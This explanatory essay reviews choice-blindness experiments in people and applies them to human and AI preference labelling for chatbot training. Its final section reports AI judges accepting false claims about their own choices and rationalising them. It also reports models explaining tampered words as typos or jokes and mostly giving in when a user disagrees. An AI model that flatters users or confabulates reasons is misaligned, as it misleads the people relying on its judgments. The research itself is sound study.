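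The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to read out each statement and say where they stood on it. The other half also had to explain why. A few minutes later, everyone rated the same statements again on paper, mixed in with new ones, and they did so once more about a week later. The researchers revealed what they had done only after this last rating.

This table shows how often people's later ratings fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer:

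| Type of answer | Minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered but corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

The bottom row is the benchmark, because some people change sides between surveys without any interference. Compared with that row, accepting a false answer had a large effect, which shrank considerably within a week but did not disappear.

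As with the faces, part of the difference between accepted and corrected answers may have existed beforehand. Participants had been more confident about the altered answers they corrected (an average of 70 out of 100) than about those they accepted (56), and weakly held opinions may change more anyway. Because the software chose at random which answers to alter, a fairer estimate compares all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with all the unaltered ones. On that comparison, an alteration moved later ratings by about 13 points out of 100 after a few minutes and by between four and five after a week. These averages include people who noticed the change, so the effect on those who did not notice must have been larger.

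When people accepted a false answer and only stated their position, their views later moved about 17 points further towards that answer than the views of people who had corrected theirs. The shift was almost ten points larger still among those who also had to explain the position, so giving reasons seems to have strengthened the effect. Strandberg and colleagues report fully replicating their findings with 232 more people. In that second experiment, participants who did better on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more of the alterations, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

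However, across all altered answers, accepted or not, asking people for reasons made no significant difference to how far their opinions moved. Those who had to explain themselves corrected slightly more of the alterations, 53% against 44%, though this gap could be due to chance. Being asked for reasons may give people another chance to notice that something is wrong, and entrench the false answer in those who miss it. Alternatively, it may have led people with firmer opinions to correct the alterations, leaving a more easily swayed group among those who accepted them. The published comparisons do not rule out this second explanation.

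Asking people for reasons is a risky way to check whether they endorse something. A tenant who has to say what is good about her letter may examine it more carefully, as a developer might reasonably expect, but if she misses the difference, she will have spent a minute persuading herself that the letter is good.

### Remembering the original answer

Other experiments found much weaker effects, or none. Taya and colleagues had 32 people in Singapore choose between pairs of faces on a computer. On some trials participants only chose a face. On others they also typed a reason for their choice while looking at the face they had chosen or, on five trials, the one they had rejected. About six minutes later they rated every face separately. Their preference for the face they had originally chosen was stronger after they had explained a real choice than after they had only chosen, and weaker after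 they had explained a swapped one. Even after a swap, they rated the face they had originally chosen higher on average.

About 16 days later, 25 of the participants rated the faces again online. Their preference for the face they had originally chosen was now virtually the same whether or not the researchers had swapped it.

Taya and colleagues also tested whether preferences changed less when participants reported the swap at the time. They found no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the results of Johansson and colleagues. But this comparison used only 60 trials from 12 people, and the average difference was in the expected direction, so it is weak evidence that noticing the swap makes no difference.

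Sagana and colleagues found stronger evidence against lasting change when they altered people's ratings of how sympathetic a face looked. Participants hardly ever gave the altered figure when asked for their original ratings. This is more striking because they missed more of the alterations than the usually quoted figure suggests. That figure, nearly 41%, comes from the abstract, but according to the results section participants detected 107 of the 264 alterations, so they missed about 59%.

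Participants recalled their exact original rating in only 46% of cases, whether or not the researchers had altered it. In the altered cases, they came within one point of the original 84.5% of the time and within one point of the false figure 9.5% of the time. But recalled ratings were on average about half a point away from the originals after an alteration and about a quarter of a point away without one, and the errors tended towards the false figure. This happened even to people who had noticed the alteration at the time.

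Sagana and colleagues could not be sure that participants were remembering anything. Some may have looked at the face again and given it a new rating, which would often match the first because their taste had not changed. This distinction may matter less to a developer than to a memory researcher, because either way the participant's answer was close to the original rating and far from the substitute.

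The false version was much more persuasive in an experiment on witnesses. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film in which two men kidnap a young woman at a bus stop. The participants then marked how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". The researchers used removable stickers to alter three of each person's answers, discussed the answers with them, and then gave them a second questionnaire about the film.

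Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers and accepted 39%. Of the accepted answers, 68% changed in the direction of the alteration on the second questionnaire, whereas only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. The 68% includes people who moved from a definite answer to "don't know", so not all of them had adopted the false version. People are also more likely to accept a false answer about a detail they barely saw, and would have answered less consistently about it anyway. These points account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

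Participants who corrected an altered answer did not always return to their original one. When they moved the altered mark back, 64% of the new marks were closer to the false answer than the original had been, and only 17% matched the original exactly. If the same thing happens with drafts, a tenant who asks for changes to the first draft of a letter may accept a second draft that is still partly shaped by the first.

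Other participants accepted the false answer but reinterpreted it. One had originally disagreed with the statement that the older man jumps into the car and drives away, but later found their mark in the middle of the scale. They explained that they had meant only that he jumps in, not that he drives. Stille and colleagues left that statement out of their main analysis because its wording was too ambiguous. Instructions to an AI are often at least as ambiguous, and a user may defend an unexpected result by reinterpreting the request to fit it.

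Stille and colleagues also describe earlier studies with very different results. In one, people accepted only about 10% of altered answers about whether they had broken rules. In a set of laboratory experiments on identifying suspects, witnesses accepted few or no swapped identifications. When 37 people made their identifications again a day later, only two chose differently, and neither chose the substituted face. Changes were more common in an online study, where 54% of witnesses who had missed a swap changed their identification, and 57% of those who changed it did so to match the swap. People evidently do not accept every false record of what they said, and they seem particularly unlikely to accept one about their own conduct.

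### Why some changes last and others don't

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. Sagana and colleagues asked people what rating they had given before, while Strandberg and colleagues asked what they thought now. People can accurately remember opposing a policy and still have changed their minds about it. But this difference cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Stille and colleagues also asked about memory, in their case memory of a film, and found large shifts.

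Whether participants argued for the false answer does not clearly explain the different results either. All participants gave reasons except half of those in the political study, where reading out a false position was enough to shift people's views. The kind of argument may matter, however. Sagana's and Taya's participants typed brief comments about strangers' faces, while those in the other two studies defended a position aloud to another person. Speaking to someone probably makes people more eager to stay consistent, and a political argument is easier to remember and reuse than a comment about a face.

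The effect in the political study shrank within a week, so delay clearly makes a difference. Stille and colleagues left no gap between the discussion and the second questionnaire. They acknowledge that their participants may have been repeating what they had just said, so it is hard to infer a lasting change in memory. Taya's participants waited more than twice as long as Strandberg's, and a small effect would have been hard to detect among only 25 people.

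Another difference fits the pattern at least as well, which is whether participants had learned about the trick before they answered:

| Experiment | Later question | Delay | Knew of the trick? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Which face do you prefer? | Same session | No | Large shift |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Do you agree with this policy? | Minutes, then a week | No | Large shift, partly faded after a week |
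| Stille and colleagues | What happened in the film? | None | No | Large shift |
| Sagana and colleagues | What was your original rating? | Short | Yes | Slight drift |
| Taya and colleagues, first rating | How attractive is this face? | Six minutes | No | Moderate shift |
| Taya and colleagues, second rating | How attractive is this face? | About 16 days | Yes | No shift |

Sagana and colleagues told participants that some of their ratings were false before asking for the originals. Taya and colleagues explained the experiment at the end of the first session, so the people who rated the faces two weeks later knew that the computer had sometimes shown them the wrong one. Self-perception theory would predict a weaker effect in both cases, because people who learn that a choice was not theirs can no longer treat it as evidence of what they like. None of these experiments tested this prediction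 by telling only some participants about the trick, and the studies differ in too many other ways for the table to prove it.

If knowing about the trick does matter, the experiments with the larger effects are the better guide to AI, because nobody tells the tenant that her letter may differ from the one she asked for. She keeps believing it is what she wanted, and may repeat its reasoning to her neighbour or use it as a model for the next letter.

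### Asking a second time

Suppose a developer is unsure how much to trust the tenant's "yes" and asks her again a week later. She says yes again, and adds that the lease clause was the right thing to lead with. Her second answer is further evidence that the AI did what she intended only if her first answer reported her preference without changing it.

The experiments suggest that endorsing a position can help produce the preference that the endorsement appears to report. In the study by Strandberg and colleagues, participants' final ratings supported the reversed position in 41% of the cases where they had accepted it. Participants wrote these ratings by hand, without prompting. The ratings were sincere and may well have described what participants thought by then, but they were no evidence that the altered answers had reflected their views from the start. Johansson and colleagues make the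 general point that measuring any preference might change it.

The same applies to signs of satisfaction after the tenant's first "yes", such as a good review or a request for another letter in the same style. These may show that she likes the letter now, but none is independent of her having accepted it, and whether the letter is what she meant is a separate question.

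## Studies of whether people notice a swap and say nothing

A participant who does not report a swap may have missed it, or may have noticed it and said nothing at the time. Psychologists call the second case covert detection.

Whether people notice the swap affects how to interpret the reasons they give. The man who praised the woman's earrings was badly wrong about his own choice if he hadn't noticed the swap, but if he had, his answer shows only that he was willing to go along with it.

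Moore and Haggard's 2006 commentary raised the possibility of covert detection, in which people notice a swap and say nothing. The Lund researchers doubted that this happened, but neither side had an experiment designed to test for it.

### Eight swaps and an eye tracker

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, run at the University of Tübingen. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the picture in each pair that they thought had the higher rating in a photography contest. After each choice they looked at a cross for two and a half seconds, then at a single picture for five seconds. On 16 trials they also explained aloud why they had chosen that picture. On eight of these, the computer had shown them the picture they had rejected, with no sleight of hand to persuade them that it must be theirs.

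An eye tracker measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised or alert. At the end, the experimenter asked whether participants had noticed anything special, then revealed that the computer had swapped some of the pairs. Participants then received a sheet showing all 30 pairs and marked the ones they thought it had swapped.

Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time, far more than the 13% in the original face experiment, but the rate rose with each swap, and only ten of the 41 participants objected to the first one. On the sheet, they marked 84.5% of the swapped pairs and wrongly marked about 3% of the others. They marked 115 of the 138 swaps that they had clearly let pass.

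Ten people never objected. They later marked an average of 6.7 of the eight swapped pairs, about as many as everyone else. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. One participant was visibly startled by the first two swaps and protested on seeing the pictures, but explained the supposed choices anyway, assuming this was part of the experiment.

Nine of the ten gave that assumption as their reason for keeping quiet. People who had objected to only some swaps gave different reasons. Of the 13 who explained themselves, 11 had thought they pressed the wrong key and seven had suspected a fault in the experiment (they could give more than one reason). Some waited until they were sure. One participant, who had wondered about earlier swaps, spoke up at the sixth to say "I'm pretty sure I selected the other image."

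A user of an AI might keep quiet for similar reasons. The tenant could assume that the AI had a reason for not doing what she asked, or that she had typed something misleading.

Participants were more likely to object to a swap when they had been confident in their choice, but confidence was less strongly related to whether they marked the swap afterwards. Grassi and colleagues infer that people often noticed swaps of choices they cared little about and went along with them. Several participants said while explaining a swapped picture that the two had been much alike, or that the decision had been fifty-fifty. The researchers offered half the participants a chance to win a 50-euro voucher for correct answers, but this made no measurable difference.

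### How conclusive the evidence is

Grassi and colleagues describe their evidence of covert detection as conclusive. The most persuasive part is what people said before the experimenter revealed the swaps. When asked only whether they had noticed something special, 30 of the 41 described the swaps, four did not, and seven have no recorded answer. At least three of the 30 had never objected during the experiment. They could not have been pretending to have noticed in order to save face, because nobody had told them there was a trick.

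In the original face experiment, by contrast, participants did not report most swaps, even after the researchers had questioned them and revealed the trick. Either people noticed the card trick far less often, or they were more reluctant to accuse an experimenter who had just handed them the photograph.

The marks on the sheet are weaker evidence. A participant who sees a lake beside a mountain may remember talking about the lake, realise that they would have chosen the mountain, and conclude that the computer swapped them. They could do this without having noticed anything at the time. In the experiment by Sagana and colleagues on ratings of faces, people recalled their original ratings fairly well even when they had not challenged an altered one, so remembering a choice does not show that someone compared it with the outcome. Repeated swaps add to the problem, because someone who becomes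 suspicious at the fourth can work out what happened at the first. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that memory and later inference may have affected these answers.

They also report that up to 80% of participants showed covert detection. This figure counts everyone who let at least one swap pass, including people who objected to most of them, so it doesn't measure the share of swaps that people silently noticed. They estimate that share at 65.5% of all unreported swaps across the two experiments.

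The average hides a large difference between the experiments. In the second, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in black and white, much as in the Lund studies:

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Swaps marked afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly marked | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Unreported swaps marked afterwards | 83.3% | 29.4% |
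| Swaps neither reported nor marked | 7.0% | 26.1% |

People objected to face swaps about as often as to photograph swaps, but they were much worse at identifying the face swaps later. This was partly because they forgot, since they later marked only 53% of the face swaps they had noticed and reported at the time.

One can roughly correct for this by assuming that people who silently noticed a swap were as likely to mark it later as people who had objected, and that people marked swaps they had missed as often as they wrongly marked unswapped pairs. On these assumptions, participants silently noticed about 47% of the unreported face swaps and 96% of the unreported photograph swaps. These estimates are too low if objecting aloud makes a swap easier to remember, and too high if people worked out afterwards what must have happened. Even so, they suggest that people often noticed swaps of both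 kinds of picture without saying so, and that many people also missed the face swaps.

Answers to the questions at the end of the face experiment also suggest that some people notice a swap and say nothing. Before the experimenter revealed the swaps, 11 of 20 participants mentioned them. Afterwards, all 22 who answered claimed to have noticed. Grassi and colleagues think many had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment and not worth mentioning. Some may have assumed this, but we would also expect a jump from about half to everyone if people dislike admitting that a trick fooled them.

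### What the pupils add

Pupil size is a useful measure because participants cannot easily adjust it to please an experimenter. With the colour photographs, pupils widened more after a swap than after an unswapped choice. On a standardised scale, the difference was 0.65 for swaps that participants reported at the time and 0.53 for those they identified only afterwards. For swaps they never identified, it was 0.25, which could be due to chance. But the researchers had usable recordings of only 16 such trials, from 11 people, so they could not have detected a modest effect reliably.

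With faces, pupils widened as much after swaps that participants neither reported nor identified (0.53) as after swaps they reported (0.52). Before analysing the data, Grassi and colleagues had expected no widening after the first kind of swap, because they thought participants had probably not noticed it. Perhaps participants noticed these swaps and forgot them within the hour, or perhaps pupils can respond to an unexpected picture without the person becoming aware that anything is wrong.

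The Lund researchers had already found that people's pupils widened after swaps they did not report, and interpreted this as a sign of mental effort by people unaware of the manipulation. Grassi and colleagues object that the Lund study did not ask participants to identify the swaps afterwards, and so may have mixed swaps people missed with swaps they noticed but did not mention. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the widening always reflects awareness. Their experiments also lacked a comparison in which participants see the rejected picture without being told they chose it, so some of the widening might be a response to the picture rather than to the false claim about it.

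When the researchers used pupil size to judge whether a trial with colour photographs contained a swap, they were right 65.5% of the time. They did no better than chance at telling reported swaps from unreported ones. This is what they would expect if people had noticed both, but it also means that they cannot tell from a wide pupil on a particular trial whether that person was keeping quiet.

### Objections that come only when someone asks

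German high-school students were also much more likely to report a swap after an experiment than during it. In the first experiment in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 students aged 11 to 16 chose between two options for school items such as T-shirts and vending machines. When the item was a classroom chair, the computer swapped their choice. About 10% objected when they wrote down their reasons, but about 56% identified the swap in a questionnaire at the end.

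Students read a false statement in the questionnaire that some participants' choices had been altered and others' had not. They then said which group they thought they were in, and those who thought they were in the altered group had to identify the affected choices. Lucky guesses cannot easily explain the 56%, since there were five pairs and naming an unswapped one did not count as detection. But as with the sheet of photographs, some students may have recognised the swap only when the questionnaire gave them a reason to look for it.

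The students also completed a scale measuring their need for approval. Those who scored higher were no less likely to report the swap, during the experiment or after it. Most earlier studies had found the same. This makes it unlikely that people let swaps pass mainly because they want the experimenter to like them. But the scale would not identify people who kept quiet for another reason, such as thinking they had pressed the wrong key.

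In the second experiment, 117 younger children, aged seven to ten, chose between toys, such as a lion and a tiger, and an experimenter swapped them inside a box. The children objected on the spot to between 51% and 57% of the swaps, and asking them afterwards raised the figure only slightly. They may have behaved differently from the students because they found the toys easier to tell apart than the students found the chairs, or because they were quicker to complain. The tasks were too different for the two experiments to show which explanation is right.

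*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* separates objections into three stages. The researchers showed 119 people films of minor crimes and asked them to pick out the culprits from line-ups. Two days later, participants explained their four decisions as if to a judge, but the researchers had altered two of them. Participants objected to 18.9% of the alterations at once. They reported another 5.5% when asked in a questionnaire whether anything had seemed strange, and 36.6% more after the questionnaire raised the possibility that some choices had been altered. The last figure may include a fair number of guesses, because half the decisions had been altered.

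Few witnesses reported the swap when asked an open question about anything strange. If most of those who kept quiet had been aware of it, this question should have given them an easy opportunity to say so, as it did in Tübingen. Most of the late reports came only after the questionnaire mentioned the possibility of a swap. After two days, many witnesses may have had a vague doubt that they could not put into words until they read about that possibility.

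Participants' average confidence in altered decisions fell from 69% before the alteration to 44% after it, compared with a fall from 71% to 66% for unaltered decisions. The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed a mismatch without feeling sure enough to object. But the average includes people who did object, who could account for much of the drop.

Before explaining their choices, some of these witnesses read a warning that procedural errors can occur. They objected sooner, though no more often overall, but the evidence that the warning caused this is limited. During the first explanations, they objected significantly more than each of the two groups that would be warned later, but not significantly more than the group that was never warned. Up to that point, all three of those comparison groups had been treated the same way.

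Guided interviews may work better than warnings. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), cite a 2013 experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues in which people detected 33% of swaps without an elicitation interview and 80% with one. In an elicitation interview, a trained interviewer helps someone recall a particular experience and describe it step by step. This could have helped people remember what they had chosen and so notice more swaps. It could also have made them more willing to speak up, because the interviewer's interest in the original choice implies that it matters. The two percentages don't separate these effects, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people could report many of the swaps they leave unreported.

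### When the experimenter seems incompetent

Marchant and colleagues changed how much participants trusted the experimenters. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known. They reasoned that participants normally assume psychologists don't hand back the wrong picture, and that this assumption might outweigh a faint impression that something is off.

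In the first experiment, 77 university students chose between pairs of women's faces on a computer. When the chosen face reappeared, students explained their preference by clicking one of seven buttons. Six buttons named features such as the eyes or mouth, and the seventh read "I chose the other card". The computer swapped the faces on trials 7, 10 and 14.

For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the experiment after trial 8, and the student went to find help. An actor playing a researcher either dealt with the problem confidently or admitted that he lacked the skills to fix it. After three minutes he typed a command and the experiment resumed. The control group had no error and met no actor. The table gives the share of each group that clicked the seventh button on each swap:

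| | Trial 7, before the error | Trial 10 | Trial 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter seemed competent | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Experimenter seemed incompetent | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| Control group | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The groups were alike before the error. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher objected, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about 12 people and about three. By the last swap the differences were no longer statistically significant, partly because the control group had begun to object more often.

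In the second experiment, with 41 students, the same actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and spoke either well or badly of the laboratory. Of the students who heard bad things, 25% objected to the first swap, compared with none of those who heard good things. In the third experiment, 442 people read an online welcome message designed to make the researchers seem more or less experienced. Again, people who expected less of the researchers objected more to the first swap, but the difference was only just significant. In both experiments, the difference had faded by the second swap.

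Marchant and colleagues explain these results with an idea from signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether a faint signal is real. A swap produces an uncertain sense of error, and a person reports the swap only if that sense passes a threshold. Someone who thinks mistakes are likely sets a lower threshold, so they will catch more real swaps but should also object more often when nothing was swapped.

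False objections rose slightly in two of the experiments. Students who had heard bad things about the laboratory objected to 2.9% of unswapped choices, compared with 0.4% for those who had heard good things. In the online experiment the figures were 3.9% and 2.4%, but the seventh button was labelled "I actually prefer the other face", so some of these objections may have come from people who had changed their minds. In the first experiment, the rate of false objections was between 1.6% and 3.1% and did not differ significantly between the groups.

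That last result is hard to explain by a change in threshold alone. If the incompetent researcher had only made students readier to complain, false objections should have risen noticeably along with correct ones. They didn't, which suggests that students also began to look more carefully, although the numbers are too small to be sure. The experiments therefore show that trust affects whether people object, but not how much of the effect comes from noticing more swaps and how much from speaking up more often about the ones they notice.

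These results also suggest that embarrassment doesn't fully explain why people stay silent. Students could object with one click, without accusing anybody, and the button's presence implied that the computer might show the wrong card. Yet the control group objected to only 18% of swaps. Those who noticed and still didn't click must have had some other reason, such as doubting their memory.

### Rejecting the right face

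Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people who accept a swap often don't recognise the option they wanted when they get it. They should recognise it if they usually know which option they wanted. The paper is the Lund group's most relevant evidence, although it appeared before the Tübingen study and so does not answer it directly.

Eighty people looked at 38 pairs of faces for three seconds each. Images of playing cards then covered the faces, and participants moved a mouse cursor to the position of the one they preferred. On some trials the computer swapped the faces behind the cards. On others it forced the cursor off course, to the position of the face the participant had not chosen. Sometimes it did both, so that the cursor went to the wrong place but the participant's preferred face appeared there. Participants could reject any result by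 clicking "I actually prefer the other face". They did so at these rates:

| | Preferred face appeared | Rejected face appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor went where they aimed | 1.6% | 23% |
| Cursor went off course | 59% | 73% |

The wrong face alone raised the rejection rate by about 21 percentage points, and the wrong movement alone raised it by about 57. When the movement felt wrong, most people rejected the face they had just tried to select, and they were highly confident about it. When they later chose between the same faces again, they were less likely to pick the one they had originally preferred.

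Politeness cannot explain why participants reject the right face, since someone who silently recognises it has no social reason to do so. Vogel and colleagues think people may rely on a rule such as "if my cursor went to the wrong place, this can't be my choice" instead of comparing the face with what they wanted. The result fits badly with the idea that people accurately monitor their choices and just don't report mistakes.

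Still, these participants had good reason to think something had gone wrong, because the cursor had not followed their movements. Some may have clicked the button to correct the movement without looking closely at the face. The experiment shows that a conspicuous error can override people's memory of a stranger they saw briefly. It doesn't show what would happen with a choice people remember well. Grassi and colleagues expect choice blindness to be weak or absent with familiar faces, and mention an experiment in which children detected about 85% of swaps between chocolate brands they knew.

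In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, the Lund researchers Vogel, Johansson and Hall (2022) told online participants to look for outcomes that did not match their choices. Participants still accepted some mismatched outcomes as their own. Since their task was to report mismatches, they had nothing to gain by keeping quiet about one, so it is reasonable to conclude that people sometimes fail to notice swaps. The result is a further reason to doubt that most people would spot swaps immediately if told to look.

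The two sides are now closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Vogel and colleagues propose that people accept a wrong outcome when their belief that the feedback is reliable outweighs the signs that it is not. In his thesis, Vogel attributes choice blindness to both automatic monitoring and reasoning. Grassi and colleagues also accept that a convincing trick can persuade people that they have misremembered their own choice. Such people have noticed a mismatch and explained it away, so they do not fit neatly into either "noticed and said nothing" or "did not notice".

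### Drawing out the objection

Which explanation is right matters for theories of self-knowledge, because if most people who accept swaps have noticed them, the experiments are poor evidence that we are ignorant of our own choices. The Tübingen results give good reason to doubt any estimate of that ignorance based only on how many people don't complain.

The tenant says "yes" whether she missed the change of emphasis or saw it and blamed her own typing, so a developer who counts approvals has the same problem in both cases.

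The explanations call for different remedies. A tenant who has not noticed the swap needs something to compare the letter with, such as a note of what she meant to stress or an interviewer who helps her remember it. Inviting her to complain will not help. If she has noticed, she may need only a reason to think that the AI is at fault and that saying so is worthwhile. Marchant and colleagues' results suggest that a visible sign of fallibility could help, at least briefly. The eyewitness results suggest that a general notice that errors can occur is less promising.

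Asking "Did you want the letter to open with your son?" might work in both cases. A tenant who had missed the difference would learn of it, and one who had noticed it would learn that it was worth mentioning. But the developer would have to know about the son to ask the question, and can't learn about him from the tenant's "yes".

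## An experiment that swapped AI responses

The experiments described so far swapped faces, foods, photographs, chairs and survey answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped AI-written text. AI companies pay people, known as annotators, to compare two AI responses to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then train a chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

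Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had built for training chatbots. For each pair, they read a conversation and selected the better of two possible next responses, shown side by side. After half of these choices, a new page displayed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and participants typed a reason for choosing it. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one they had just rejected.

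Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none of their four swaps. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, which assumes the 200 swaps were independent. But 11 people made all the objections, and allowing for that would widen the interval by a percentage point or two on each side.

### What the reasons described

One conversation began with the question of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a response saying that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate" and mentioned the comparison with the moon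 and the sun.

That comparison appears only in the rejected response, so it cannot be why the participant chose the other one. But this case is less clear than that of the man who admired earrings the woman he chose had not worn, because both responses connect the name with something bright in the sky. The participant may have chosen the original response for that connection, then described the connection using the words on the screen.

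The participant does seem to have stopped checking whether the text answered the question. The displayed response calls Lucifer a planet and never explains how the Devil got the name. Someone who checked only whether it was on topic would have found nothing wrong. The tenant's letter could pass a similar check because her son appears in it.

Wu sorted the reasons from all 200 swaps according to which response they described:

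| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A reason that fitted the displayed response, which they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| A reason that fitted the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason too vague to trace to either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |
| A statement that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |

In about one case in five, participants clearly drew on the content of the response they had not chosen. They more often described the response they had chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. One participant wrote that the response "went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true of the chosen response but not of the displayed one.

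Wu interprets reasons like this as a sign of implicit detection, in which participants remember their choice but can't identify the swap. Another possible explanation is that they didn't read the page. Participants had compared the two responses moments earlier and were asked for a reason about a second after choosing. Anyone who already knew why they preferred a response could have started typing without looking at the text above the box. If so, they honestly explained the choice they had made, and it would be misleading to say they endorsed the response they had rejected.

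The sorting may also contain mistakes. Language models did most of it. Wu checked their work by hand, and a second round of checks by other models moved 13 reasons to a different category. Wu sorted only the reasons that followed swaps. Sorting those from ordinary trials too would have shown how often this procedure links a reason to a response the participant had not chosen.

### How far to trust the 91%

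Language models also judged the reasons participants gave, counting one as an objection only if it explicitly said that the displayed response was not the one the participant had selected. A participant who wrote that the response was inaccurate and failed to answer the question would have been counted as accepting it, even though people would not usually write that about a response they preferred.

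Wu notes that 91% is close to the 87% of swaps that went unreported in the original face experiment. But the Lund researchers counted a swap as detected if a participant gave any sign of thinking something had gone wrong. Under that rule, Wu's figure would have been the same or lower. The two models that applied Wu's stricter rule gave the same result in every case, which shows that the rule was easy to follow but not that it was a good one. Wu also does not report how often people objected to responses they really had chosen, so the 9% cannot be compared with a rate of false objections.

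In a questionnaire after the task, nine participants who had never objected described the swap. Together with the 11 who had objected, they made up 40% of the sample. As in the Tübingen study, it is unclear how many of the nine had noticed the swap during the task.

Participants may also have had little reason to object, because many seem to have had no strong preference. Each pair in the dataset has a label showing which response an earlier annotator preferred. Wu's participants agreed with these labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A person could reach 56% by agreeing with the label on one pair in eight and guessing on the rest.

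This could mean that participants were not paying attention, that the responses were about equally good, or that the labels are unreliable. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the original annotators only about 63% of the time. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 50 language models on several datasets, and the models matched this dataset's labels about 55% of the time on average. Inattention cannot explain the models' result, so the response pairs and their labels are probably at least part of the problem.

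Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no real preference to report and construct one on the spot. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot on people's judgements.) When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their analysis, the majority view of what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the responses seemed much alike to Wu's participants, their silence is weak evidence of how people react when an AI gets something they care about wrong.

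Participants were also judging answers to questions other people had asked. They could prefer one account of the morning star to the other, but they had no goal of their own for the response to meet. The tenant knows what she wanted, and living in a cold flat reminds her of it. In the Swedish survey on current issues, where people could consult their own views, they immediately corrected about half of the reversed answers.

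In one respect the tenant is worse off than Wu's participants, who had seen both texts side by side a few seconds before the swap. She can only compare the finished draft with her rough idea of the letter she wanted, and the draft may well replace that idea as she reads.

Wu's paper is a single-author preprint with 50 participants. It gives good reason to expect that people will often let a swap of AI text pass, but its 91% figure is a weak basis for predicting how often they would do so in other settings. A larger study in which people wrote their own requests would be much more informative.

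### AI judges

Developers also use language models instead of human annotators to compare responses. Wu therefore tested whether 15 of these AI judges would detect a false claim about their choices. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. The next message calmly stated that the model had chosen the other response. For example, a model that had picked Response B would receive "Great, so you preferred Response A", followed by a request to explain what made A stronger.

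Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. In a preliminary test, DeepSeek-V3 first dismissed Response A as unhelpful and repetitive. After the false claim, it praised A for directly addressing the request and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

Most of the models did far better than the human participants, but they had an easier task. The models' original choices and reasons were still in the conversation, which a language model processes again each time it replies. The human participants would have had the same advantage if the page had also displayed their original choice and reasons.

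Wu then repeated the test with the models' reasons removed, so that the conversation contained only the letter of the response each had chosen. Four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, with its acceptance rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly all the false claims, and one did better without its reasons than with them. The paper's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which could suggest that so large an increase was typical.

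According to Wu, some models detect a false claim by comparing it with their own earlier words, while others judge the two responses again. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments that help explain why the earlier words matter. Researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options, but the model had no particular choice to remember until it wrote one down. Once the conversation contained a choice, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases, and its explanations followed it too. A model can therefore give reasons for whatever choice the conversation attributes to it, even if those reasons had nothing to do with how the choice was made.

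However, models may have access to more than the visible text. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers wrote the beginning of a model's answer and asked the model whether the answer had been tampered with. The model could detect the planted words when they departed from the topic it had been going to write about. When the researchers altered its internal record of that topic to match the planted words, it no longer identified them as planted. Altering the record in the other direction could make the model deny writing words it had produced. The model's check is closer to comparing an outcome with an intention than to looking up an earlier answer.

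Most AI models that anyone can download and run do not correctly identify tampering with their answers. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 such models by replacing every "the" in their answers with an unrelated word while they were still writing. Fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted. Some models remarked on the odd word but explained it as a typo, a mistake in the user's question or a joke of their own. One claimed to have been "trying to be playful". These explanations look much like confabulation in people, although many of the altered answers also became incoherent.

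### When the user openly disagrees

Wu also tested what happened when the user described the model's choice correctly but disagreed with it. The user wrote that the other response was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Because of a coding error, two of the 15 models received a message that combined this disagreement with a false claim about their choice, so Wu left them out. The other 13 gave way at a median rate of 91.4%.

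Most of these models had rejected false claims about what they had chosen. The user had just correctly stated what the models had chosen, so forgetting that choice does not explain why they gave in. In studies of people, researchers have found it much harder to tell whether participants failed to notice a swap or went along with the experimenter.

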